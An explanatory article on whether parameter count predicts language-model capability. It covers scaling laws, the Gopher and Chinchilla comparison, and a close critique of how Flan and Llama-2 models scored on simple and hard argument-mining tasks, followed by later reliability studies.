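# Model Size as a Predictor of Capability on Simple and Hard Tasks

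## What model size measures and why larger models are expected to score higher

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts to improve those predictions. Developers commonly release a model in several sizes, and on average the largest scores highest, as most people choosing among them expect. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Computational Argumentation* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports exceptions on tasks such as picking out the claims in a debate. On the harder tasks, a model with 3 billion parameters performed about as well as one with 20 billion. On simple tasks with minimal input, a 7-billion-parameter model beat the 13-billion-parameter version of the same model. How much these results matter depends partly on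 what a parameter count measures and why larger models are expected to score higher.

### Parameters, tokens and training compute

Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. The training procedure then checks which token did come next and nudges each parameter so as to make that token more probable. The number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, together fix most of the cost. That cost is the training compute, C: the total arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token,

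C ≈ 6ND.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived the rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Predicting one token uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, another 4N. The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as relating tokens to one another across a long passage, but it is close enough for most purposes. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted operations more fully for six models and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times the simple figure.

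Researchers judge pretraining by the loss, where lower is better. The loss for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the reported figure is the average over a large body of text. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 0.135.

### The scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text and found that the loss fell along smooth curves:

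L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

In the last formula, C is measured in petaflop-days, each about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the formula assumes that the developer divides the budget well between size and data. Each of the other two formulas holds only while the quantity it leaves out is plentiful. For example, adding parameters lowers the loss as the first formula predicts only if the model has enough training text. The exponents are small, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84.

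Based on the same fits, Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any additional compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this approach, training GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion, all on roughly 300 billion tokens.

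Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, went over the question again with more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to size and data together:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The term in N is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the term in D is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. If D is fixed, a larger N always gives a lower predicted loss. The formula therefore gives a reason to expect larger models to do better, provided the training data stays the same.

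If the developer instead holds compute fixed, a larger model must train on fewer tokens, because C ≈ 6ND. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets and plotted final loss against size. For each budget, loss fell as size increased, reached a minimum at the best size, and then rose. As the budget grew, the best N and the best D grew at about the same rate, so ten times the compute called for roughly three times the parameters and three times the tokens.

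They traced the disagreement with the earlier advice largely to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters and normally shrinks as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule for all their runs. Partway through such a run, the learning rate is still too high, so a loss measured at that point makes training on less data look worse than it is. Many of the earlier models were also small, with under 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

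The general form of the newer formula is more reliable than its exact numbers. Hoffmann and colleagues derived it using one of three methods, which do not fully agree. For a model with 67 billion parameters, the formula gives 4.1 trillion training tokens, while a direct reading of the training curves gives 1.5 trillion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, also cites evidence that better data lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as an empirical model that holds over the measured range, and warns against reading it as a universal theorem.

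All these formulas predict the loss, which is the average error in predicting text, rather than the score on a given task. The loss averages over commas, surnames, lines of code and the last steps of arguments, so a fall of a few hundredths does not show which of these became easier to predict. Inferring accuracy on a task such as stance detection from the loss is a separate and less certain step.

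### Gopher and Chinchilla

Gopher was far too large for its compute budget, according to the new analysis. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as much text with about the same compute. The table compares the two models. Its loss figures come from putting each model's N and D into the formula above. MMLU tests models on exam questions in 57 subjects, and guessing scores 25 percent.

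| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute by 6ND | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss slightly relative to Gopher's, but its additional training data lowers it by much more. Chinchilla also scored higher on most of the tests given to both models. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied language problems, it averaged 65.1 percent, compared with Gopher's 54.4 percent.

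Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in its optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), its mix of the same text sources and, slightly, its way of splitting text into tokens. In a trial on a model of 680 million parameters, the newer training setup alone improved results, so some of the gap may not come from the trade between size and data. There were also only two runs at this scale. Still, a model four times smaller won by a wide margin with a similar amount of computation, which nobody would have predicted from parameter counts alone. The effect of size depends on the amount and quality of the training text and on how the developer runs the training.

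Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but later developers trained their models on far more data than it suggests. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that OLMo-7B trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, 17.5 times what the rule suggests, and Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion, more than ten times. The rule minimizes the loss for a given training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model on more data than the rule suggests, because the smaller model is cheaper to run. Two models with the same number of parameters may therefore have had very different amounts of training.

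### Instruction tuning and model design

A base model has only been trained to predict text. Given a question, it may continue with another question, because questions often follow one another in text. Instruction tuning trains the model further on tasks phrased as instructions, paired with correct responses. This can change the score greatly without changing the parameter count. *UL2* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 11-billion-parameter T5 model scores 25.9 percent on MMLU, about what guessing would give, while its instruction-tuned version, Flan-T5-XXL, scores 53.7 percent. Anyone comparing models by size has to check that both were instruction-tuned or that neither was.

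The same parameter count can also mean different amounts of compute in different designs. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder processes the input and the decoder generates the output using the encoder's result. A decoder-only model joins input and output into one sequence and runs both through the same parameters. Because each token passes through only one half of an encoder-decoder model, such a model has about twice the parameters of a decoder-only model that uses the same compute, as Tay and colleagues point out. They treat their own 20-billion-parameter encoder-decoder model as roughly equal in compute to an 8-billion-parameter decoder-only model.

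In mixture-of-experts models, parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. The model's total size determines how much memory it needs. Its active size, which is smaller, determines the arithmetic per token and so replaces N in C ≈ 6ND. ST-MoE, an early example, has 269 billion parameters but takes about as much computation to run as a dense model with 32 billion.

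Whether total or active parameter count better predicts scores can depend on the task. *When Does Bigger Help?* (Babaei Giglou, Auer and D'Souza, 2026) compared dense and mixture-of-experts models from Alibaba's Qwen series on ontology learning, the building of formal vocabularies for a field of knowledge. One mixture-of-experts model had 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active, and the other had 122 billion and 10 billion. Dense models with 27 billion parameters beat the much larger mixture-of-experts models at assigning terms to their classes, as a ranking by active size would suggest. The larger mixture-of-experts models had the best results among models with downloadable weights at working out which classes belong under which, which fits a ranking by total size.

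### The Flan and Llama-2 models

The study by Chen and colleagues drew on two groups of models whose sizes are public.

| Model | Parameters | Design | Pretraining | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 3 billion | encoder-decoder | filling in missing spans of text | Flan tasks |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 11 billion | encoder-decoder | as Flan-T5-XL | Flan tasks |
| Flan-UL2 | 19.5 billion | encoder-decoder | a mixture of gap-filling and continuation, 1 trillion tokens | Flan tasks |
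| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | decoder-only | next-token prediction, 2 trillion tokens | only in the Chat version |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | decoder-only | as Llama-2-7B | only in the Chat version |

Flan is Google's collection of instruction-tuning data. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalog of language models, lists 1,836 Flan tasks for Flan-T5, some with worked reasoning, and five model sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. Flan-UL2 had much the same tuning but a different pretraining objective, so it differs from Flan-T5 in more than size. Tay and colleagues report that its loss spiked occasionally during a training run that nobody was watching closely, and that they put little thought into its exact size. After tuning, Flan-UL2 scored 55.7 percent on MMLU, only slightly above Flan-T5-XXL's 55.1 percent, despite having nearly twice the parameters.

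Meta's Llama 2 comes much closer to a controlled series. Meta trained models of 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on the same 2 trillion tokens and released all but the 34-billion one (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023, *Llama 2*). Each released size has a base version and a Chat version, which Meta trained further on example dialogues and then on human ratings of its answers. Both versions have the same parameter count, so anyone comparing the models has to state which version they used.

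### What developers disclose in late 2026

The sizes of many leading commercial models are not public. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first OpenAI model whose parameter count the company did not disclose, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. Other developers have since done the same. The 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers on what they publish, gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes size. Training tokens and compute are no easier to find. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as opaque about training data and compute.

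Anyone can count a model's parameters once its developer publishes the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, and 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports about 104 billion active parameters, under 4 percent of the total.

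The sizes of closed models can only be estimated, and the estimates are loose. In April 2026 Bojie Li of the startup Pine AI tried to infer size from how many obscure facts a model can recall, after calibrating the method on 89 open-weight models. The commentator Alan D. Thompson reports that the method put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. This estimate is probably too high, because the scoring favored small models and about a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Newer models are also not necessarily larger. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* put GPT-4o at around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 400 billion, both probably about a tenth the size of the older GPT-4.

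### Three claims about size

People who say that larger models are better may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

The claim that size predicts capability may mean that size predicts the average score within a model family, where the design, data and training method stay nearly constant. This has good support. Across the three released sizes of Llama 2, the base models improve with size in all eight groups of tests that Touvron and colleagues report, and MMLU scores rise from 45.3 to 54.8 to 68.9 percent. Even within a family, loss is a poor guide to how much a score will rise. For models with 7 and 13 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives losses of about 2.02 and 1.99. These figures are rough because the formula's constants come from other data, but the predicted gap in loss is smaller than the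 one between Gopher and Chinchilla, while the gap on MMLU is larger.

People who say that size predicts capability may mean that it does so across families, so that a 30-billion-parameter model from one developer should outscore a 13-billion-parameter model from another. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence within a single family. Touvron and colleagues tested four base models of 7 billion parameters on MMLU: Falcon scored 26.2 percent, MPT 26.8, the first Llama 35.1 and Llama 2 45.3. The 19-point spread is twice what Llama 2 gains by going from 7 to 13 billion parameters. Llama 2 13B also beat the 30-billion-parameter MPT by 8 points, though MPT stayed ahead on code. Comparisons between Flan-UL2 and Flan-T5 are partly cross-family too, despite the shared name, because the two models differ in pretraining as well as size.

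The claim that larger models do better can also mean that a larger model correctly answers every question a smaller one does, but no scaling law implies this and averages cannot establish it. If a larger model answers 55 of 100 questions correctly and a smaller one 45, the smaller model's correct answers could all be on questions the larger one missed, or all on questions it also got right. A stronger model can also do worse on whole subjects. Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.6 points on MMLU overall but did worse in four of the 57 subjects: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic.

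## How Flan and Llama-2 models compared on simple and hard argument tasks

Chen and colleagues set out to test how well language models handle arguments without further training, not to study model size, which they discuss in one paragraph of the results. They tested the five Flan and Llama-2 models, along with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, on eleven datasets for argument mining, which means finding and classifying the parts of an argument in a text. They randomly selected 500 items from each dataset.

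### Difficulty as the number of labels

The datasets cover four kinds of task. In claim detection, the model identifies whether a sentence makes a claim about a given topic. In evidence detection, it identifies whether the sentence gives evidence about the topic. In stance detection, the model classifies a sentence as supporting or attacking something, and in evidence classification it sorts a piece of evidence by type, such as a study, an anecdote or an expert's opinion. Every prompt lists the allowed labels, for example "claim" and "non claim".

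Chen and colleagues called a task simple if it has two labels and hard if it has more. Seven datasets are simple and four are hard. Among the hard ones, IBM Type and the fact-checking dataset FEVER have three labels each, and AQE Type has five. MTSD has nine because the model must judge a sentence's stance towards two targets, and each stance can be support, attack or neutral.

This definition is unambiguous and easy to apply, but it describes the form of a question better than its difficulty. Adding labels lowers the expected score from guessing, which averages 49.0 percent on the simple datasets and 23.0 percent on the hard ones. Part of any drop in accuracy between the two groups therefore comes from the lower chance level. GPT-3.5-Turbo averages slightly lower on the hard tasks (51.5 percent) than on the simple ones (55.1 percent), but it beats guessing by almost 29 points on the hard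 tasks and only about 6 on the simple ones.

Some datasets also seem to be in the wrong group. All three Flan models score between 68 and 76 percent on IBM Type, a hard dataset. On IBM Stance, a simple one, GPT-3.5-Turbo scores 33.8 percent and the smallest Flan model 27.8. The number of labels also varies with the kind of task, since all the claim and evidence detection datasets are simple and both evidence classification datasets are hard. If models rank differently on the two groups, the reason may be the kind of task and have little to do with difficulty.

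### Zero-shot scores

Chen and colleagues made three main observations about size:

- Llama-2-7B beats Llama-2-13B on simple tasks when the prompt contains no worked examples or only one. With no examples, it also wins on hard tasks.
- Larger Flan models consistently beat smaller ones on simple tasks.
- On hard tasks, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL performs about as well as the 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2, and the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XXL does remarkably well for its size.

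The table shows the zero-shot accuracy behind these statements, in percent. The averages give each dataset equal weight.

| Dataset | Labels | Guessing | Flan-T5-XL (3B) | Flan-T5-XXL (11B) | Flan-UL2 (20B) | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Claims | 2 | 50.2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 32.4 | 36.0 |
| IBM Argument | 2 | 48.0 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 63.6 | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| IAM Claims | 2 | 52.0 | 91.6 | 88.2 | 83.8 | 48.0 | 44.8 |
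| IBM Evidence | 2 | 49.2 | 69.6 | 71.6 | 64.8 | 45.2 | 25.4 |
| IAM Evidence | 2 | 51.0 | 77.4 | 82.0 | 71.4 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| IAM Stance | 2 | 45.8 | 53.8 | 61.6 | 65.0 | 11.2 | 14.6 |
| IBM Stance | 2 | 47.0 | 27.8 | 38.0 | 58.2 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| **Simple average** | | **49.0** | **64.7** | **67.5** | **68.8** | **31.2** | **29.4** |
| MTSD | 9 | 10.0 | 15.4 | 32.0 | 15.4 | 4.2 | 25.4 |
| FEVER | 3 | 29.4 | 34.2 | 34.8 | 35.4 | 29.4 | 0.4 |
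| IBM Type | 3 | 33.2 | 73.8 | 75.2 | 68.6 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| AQE Type | 5 | 19.2 | 22.2 | 56.2 | 21.6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| **Hard average** | | **23.0** | **36.4** | **49.6** | **35.3** | **10.6** | **8.7** |

The averages fit all three observations, but the individual rows are much less consistent, and several of the rankings depend on one or two datasets.

Chen and colleagues also report F1, which helps in interpreting accuracy. For a single label, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct) with recall (the share of items with that label that the model identified). Their released code averages F1 across labels, giving more weight to common ones.

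### Flan models on simple tasks

Scores rise with model size on only three of the seven simple datasets: IBM Argument, IAM Stance and IBM Stance. The rise is by far the largest on IBM Stance, from 27.8 to 38.0 to 58.2 percent. Without that dataset, the three models average 70.9, 72.4 and 70.6 percent, and the largest model comes last by a small margin. The F1 averages without it still rise with size, from 68.4 to 69.9 to 70.8, but these gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

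On IBM Stance, which has two labels, Flan-T5-XL scored 19 points below guessing, with an F1 of only 13.5. A model would get roughly these scores by giving almost every item the rarer label. If Flan-T5-XL, the smallest model, did this, its result doesn't show how well it can tell support from attack.

On IAM Claims, accuracy fell as model size increased, from 91.6 percent for Flan-T5-XL, the smallest model, to 88.2 and 83.8 percent for the larger ones. But the labels are probably very uneven. Random guessing gets 52.0 percent accuracy and an F1 of 64.3. With F1 weighted as in the released code, a gap of that size arises when about 95 percent of the items share a label. That label is presumably "non claim", since most sentences in an article are not claims about the topic. A program that always answered "non claim" would then get about 95 percent accuracy, more than any of the models. Flan-T5-XL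 may have come first because it answered "claim" least often.

The same calculation suggests that roughly 85 percent of the items in IAM Evidence share a label, so always giving that label would probably beat every Flan model there too. Accuracy on these two datasets depends heavily on how often a model gives the common answer, so the most accurate models may not be the most skilled at finding claims and evidence.

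The three Flan models are almost level on claim detection, with average accuracies of 74.9, 73.1 and 74.1 percent in order of size. Chen and colleagues chose Flan-T5-XXL to find the claims in whole debate speeches, for a separate experiment on writing replies to them, because it was fast and good at claim detection. On these averages, the 3-billion-parameter model would have been just as reasonable a choice.

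### Flan models on hard tasks

Flan-T5-XL and Flan-UL2 average 36.4 and 35.3 percent on the hard datasets, though Flan-UL2 is more than six times larger. Two models that both fail at a task will have similar scores whatever their sizes, and on three of the four datasets neither model does much better than guessing. Both have a lower F1 than random guessing on FEVER and AQE Type, and both are only about a point above it on MTSD. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between Flan-UL2 and guessing on any of the three. IBM Type is the only hard dataset on which both models clearly succeed, and the smaller Flan-T5-XL leads there by 73.8 to 68.6 percent.

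FEVER was unlikely to separate the models. The released code prompts models for "the stance of the given sentence" but includes only the sentence, with no topic or evidence for it to support or attack. The test example in the code is "Menace II Society is a motion picture." GPT-3.5-Turbo and all three Flan models score between 33.4 and 35.4 percent on this dataset, about what guessing among three options would give.

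The large gap on hard tasks is between Flan-T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, and Flan-UL2, with 20 billion. The smaller model averages 49.6 percent, 14 points more than the larger one. Almost all of this difference comes from AQE Type, where Flan-T5-XXL scores 56.2 percent and Flan-UL2 scores 21.6, and from MTSD, where they score 32.0 and 15.4. The gap is much larger than any between the two Llama models. It is weak evidence about the effect of size because the two Flan models also differ in pretraining, and Chen and colleagues have no model that would separate the two influences. On MMLU, the two Flan models score almost the same.

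Flan-T5-XL and Flan-T5-XXL are a better test of size because they differ in little else. The larger model does better on all four hard datasets and on five of the seven simple ones. Its average lead is about 13 points on hard tasks and 3 on simple ones. If anything, size matters more on hard tasks in this comparison, although MTSD and AQE Type again account for nearly all of the difference.

Chen and colleagues conclude only that factors other than model size may also affect performance on certain complex tasks, and their results support this. The stronger claim that extra parameters stop helping once a task is hard depends on the Flan-UL2 results, and the results for the two Flan-T5 models contradict it.

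The paper's appendix appears to mislabel one row of F1 scores. The row is labelled Flan-UL2, but its figures match those for Flan-T5-XXL in another version of the paper and differ from Flan-UL2's scores in the main table. The error hides the reversal between Flan-UL2 and Flan-T5-XL on hard tasks. The printed row gives Flan-UL2 an average F1 of 48.0, well above Flan-T5-XL's 32.6, but Flan-UL2's actual average is 31.1.

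### The two Llama models

On simple tasks, Llama-2-7B has a higher average accuracy than Llama-2-13B, at 31.2 percent to 29.4. This lead comes from one dataset, IBM Evidence, where the smaller model scores 45.2 percent and the larger one 25.4. Without that dataset, Llama-2-13B leads by 30.0 percent to 28.9. The larger model also scores higher on four of the seven datasets and has a higher average F1 across all seven, at 33.1 to 31.6.

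Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B each score higher on two of the hard datasets, and two large gaps determine which has the higher average. Llama-2-7B leads by 29 points on FEVER, while Llama-2-13B leads by 21 points on MTSD. Llama-2-7B is 2 points ahead on average but would be 7 points behind without FEVER. The higher scores on FEVER and MTSD may not reflect any skill, because both F1 scores are only a little above what a model would get by repeating one label. Llama-2-7B probably gave nearly the same answer to every FEVER item, and Llama-2-13B probably did much the same on MTSD.

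A more basic problem is that 20 of the two models' 22 zero-shot scores are below chance. Only Llama-2-13B's score on MTSD is above chance, and one other score equals it. Guessing between two allowed labels would get about half the items right, but Llama-2-13B got 4.0 percent on IBM Stance. If it had always answered "support" or "attack", it would have had to pick the wrong label 96 percent of the time. It is much more likely that most of its outputs were not valid labels.

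This is an inference, since the paper does not report how many answers were invalid, but the F1 scores support it. Llama-2-13B got two of 500 FEVER items right (0.4 percent), and its F1 was 0.77 percent. An F1 of nearly twice the accuracy is possible here only if the model hardly ever produced any of the three labels. If it had given valid labels for all 500 items, many more would have matched by chance.

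The released code shows how this could happen. It takes the first line of the model's output, converts it to lower case and counts it as correct only if it exactly matches the right label. An answer such as "claim." with a full stop therefore counts as wrong, as does a full sentence containing the right label. If the model starts a new line before answering, the first line is empty and the code marks the answer wrong. The comparison between the 7 and 13 billion parameter models therefore partly measures how often each model writes only a label on the first line.

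The Llama 2 models appear to have been the base versions rather than the Chat versions, though neither the paper nor the code specifies which. Chen and colleagues call them Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, the names of the base models, and the code sends them plain text without the special formatting that the Chat versions expect. If they were base models, poor zero-shot scores would be unsurprising.

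The Flan models, in contrast, all had instruction tuning, which probably explains the widest gap in the table. Flan-T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters, beats Llama-2-13B by 35 points on simple tasks and 28 on hard ones. Some of the Flan training tasks may also resemble or even include the argument datasets, which could have raised the Flan scores. Chen and colleagues do not examine this possibility.

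### Adding worked examples

If the Llama models failed mainly because they formatted their answers incorrectly, a few worked examples in the prompt should help, since each example ends with a correctly written label. Chen and colleagues found that more examples did help Llama-2-13B notably, especially on hard tasks, and that it did better overall than Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B did better on simple tasks only when the prompt contained no examples or one.

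Llama-2-7B did not benefit in the same way, and additional examples made it worse on simple tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the longer prompts added noise or unnecessary information that a smaller model handles less well. This explanation is plausible and would be a real effect of size, but they did not test it separately. The Flan models gained little from examples. Flan-T5-XL and Flan-UL2 stayed behind GPT-3.5-Turbo on hard tasks regardless of the number of examples, while Flan-T5-XXL did well on both simple and hard tasks.

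However, the models may not all have received the same number of examples. By default, the released code allows prompts of up to 2,048 tokens for Flan-UL2 but only 512 for the other four open models. If a prompt is too long, the code removes examples until it fits and leaves them out for the rest of the run. Anyone running the code can raise the limit, so this may not have affected the published results. If it did, it would have distorted the comparison between Flan-UL2 and the Flan-T5 models more than the one between the two Llama models, which share a limit.

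The wording of the prompt is another source of uncertainty. In their experiment on replying to debate speeches, Chen and colleagues averaged over three sets of prompts because zero-shot results can depend on the wording. For argument mining, the released code has only one prompt per dataset. Different wording could easily move a score by more than the 2 points that separate the Llama models, particularly when so many answers seem to have been invalid.

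### Writing and summarizing arguments

Chen and colleagues also had the models write arguments and summaries. These tasks have no list of labels, so they are not classed as simple or hard, and adding a full stop does not make an answer wrong. The scores include ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a text shares with a reference written or chosen by people.

With no examples, Llama-2-13B scored higher than Llama-2-7B at writing counter-arguments, by 7.5 to 6.4 when the prompt included the original argument's premises and by 7.9 to 5.3 when it pointed out the weak ones. The smaller model did better at extractive summarization (picking out the important passages of a document), scoring 34.5 to the larger model's 32.6 with no examples. It also led with one, three and five examples, but by less than the variation between runs that used different random examples.

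Whether Flan-UL2 outperformed the Llama models depended on the task. On short conclusions drawn from an argument, Flan-UL2 scored 21.5, while neither Llama model reached 5. On extractive summaries, it scored 22.3, about 10 points below either Llama model. The two Llama models scored much closer to each other than to Flan-UL2 on both tasks, so model family affected scores more than the increase from 7 to 13 billion parameters.

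### Later studies of argument tasks

Larger models mostly did better in later work on similar tasks. *Can Large Language Models perform Relation-based Argument Mining?* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) tested how well models decide whether one argument supports or attacks another. The tests included Llama-2 models, which were given a few fixed examples in the prompt. The largest models tested, with 70 billion parameters, performed better than the smaller ones but were slower and needed more hardware. This fits what Chen and colleagues saw once Llama-2-13B was given examples.

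*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with 46 argument tasks from 33 datasets. It tested ten open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters from five families, four of them in more than one size. All the models were instruction-tuned, which removes one of the main doubts about the Llama-2 results. Tasks with labels were scored with a form of F1 that gives rare and common labels equal weight, so a model gains little by repeating the most common answer.

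Ajjour and colleagues conclude that performance increases with model size, especially in argument mining. Their results for two versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, show how large the effect can be. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the prompts contained no examples.

| Skill | DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | DeepSeek-R1, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Argument mining | 0.306 | 0.352 |
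| Judging perspectives | 0.329 | 0.362 |
| Judging quality | 0.383 | 0.373 |
| Reasoning about arguments | 0.226 | 0.292 |
| Generating arguments | 0.789 | 0.820 |
| Average | 0.407 | 0.440 |

The larger model scores higher on four of the five skills and slightly lower on judging the quality of arguments. Its average lead is only 0.033, though it has more than four times as many parameters. Telling the smaller model to think step by step raised its average from 0.407 to 0.454, above the larger model's average without that instruction. A comparison that gave the two models different prompts could therefore have ranked the smaller one first.

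## Deciding which questions are simple and which are hard

Chen and colleagues judged difficulty by the number of labels. Researchers can measure it more directly by asking people how hard a question looks, checking how many people answer it correctly, or counting how many models get it wrong. These measures often disagree, and the choice among them affects where a larger model seems to help most.

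### Difficulty as people expect it

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) measured a question's difficulty by how hard people expect it to be. Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the BigScience research project. The models answered questions from five benchmarks, with each question asked in 15 wordings. For four of the benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues looked for a simple feature of the question that matched people's sense of its difficulty. For the fifth, which covered science, they used people's ratings directly.

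| Benchmark | Task | Measure of difficulty | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | adding two numbers of up to 100 digits | number of carries | 3,142 |
| Anagram | unscrambling a word of 3 to 20 letters | number of letters | 1,570 |
| Locality | naming the largest city within a given distance of another | how little known the city is | 2,341 |
| Science | multiple-choice questions from basic to graduate level | people's ratings | 1,544 |
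| Transforms | reformatting or editing a piece of text | length of the texts and how much they differ | 730 |

They then surveyed people and used the answers to convert each measure to a common scale from 0 to 100, where a question's score is the percentage of average people expected to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, adding 24427 and 7120 scores 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scores 50. They sorted each benchmark's questions by difficulty and divided them into 30 equal groups.

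In almost every model and benchmark, accuracy was lower on questions that people expected to be harder, so people's expectations help predict where a model will fail. Accuracy also rose as models got larger and had more training, but Zhou and colleagues found that the gains came mostly on harder questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-Turbo mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60 percent accuracy even on the easiest group of questions in any benchmark, after a correction for guessing on the science questions. The one clear exception to the general pattern was GPT-4, which answered science questions almost perfectly up to medium difficulty.

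The larger models scored at least as well as the smaller ones on easy questions and better on hard ones, so this is not a reversal, in which the smaller model would score higher on the same questions. The title's claim that models became "less reliable" refers to wrong answers, which can become more common even as accuracy improves. Zhou and colleagues classified responses as correct, wrong or avoidant, with the last category covering both refusals and text that does not answer the question. Suppose a small model answers 20 percent of questions correctly, avoids 60 percent and gets 20 percent wrong, while a larger one answers 50 percent correctly, avoids 5 percent and gets 45 percent wrong. The larger model is much more accurate, but it also gives more than twice as many wrong answers. The study found changes of this kind, especially between base models and those with instruction tuning or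 training on human feedback. Wrong answers also became more common with scale among base models alone.

The finding about harder questions is weaker evidence about size than it first appears, because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size and GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5-Turbo in its training. The effect of size is easier to isolate within groups such as the six BLOOM base models, which range from 560 million to 176 billion parameters and were trained on similar amounts of text. The easiest group in a benchmark may also contain questions that most people would expect to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues' three example locality questions have difficulty ratings between 92 and 100, and one asks for the largest city within 27 kilometers of Toronto. If these are typical, errors in the easiest group of that benchmark are not failures on easy questions. The ratings are also higher because most of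 the people surveyed were not experts.

### Easy questions and newer models

All 32 models date from 2023 or earlier. In an informal follow-up, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected examples from four models released in 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". Such examples show that the errors still happened, but they don't show how often.

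In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) measured how often models made errors on questions from fifteen older benchmarks that many researchers regarded as solved, such as school arithmetic, after removing or correcting the faulty questions. OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning setting, made no errors on ten of the fifteen, including the four simplest sets of mathematics problems. It still got 5 of 195 questions wrong on a test of what a pronoun refers to. So by early 2025 a model could do simple arithmetic without error, at least on samples of 100 to 273 questions, but it still made mistakes on some other tasks that people find easy.

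The same results include a direct test of size on easy questions, because they cover versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Across the fourteen benchmarks without images, the larger version made 58 errors on 2,752 questions and the smaller one made 108. The larger version made fewer errors on eleven benchmarks, the same number on two and one more error on the remaining one. Size still matters on these questions, since the larger model avoided almost half of the smaller one's errors, even though their overall accuracy differs by less than 2 percentage points.

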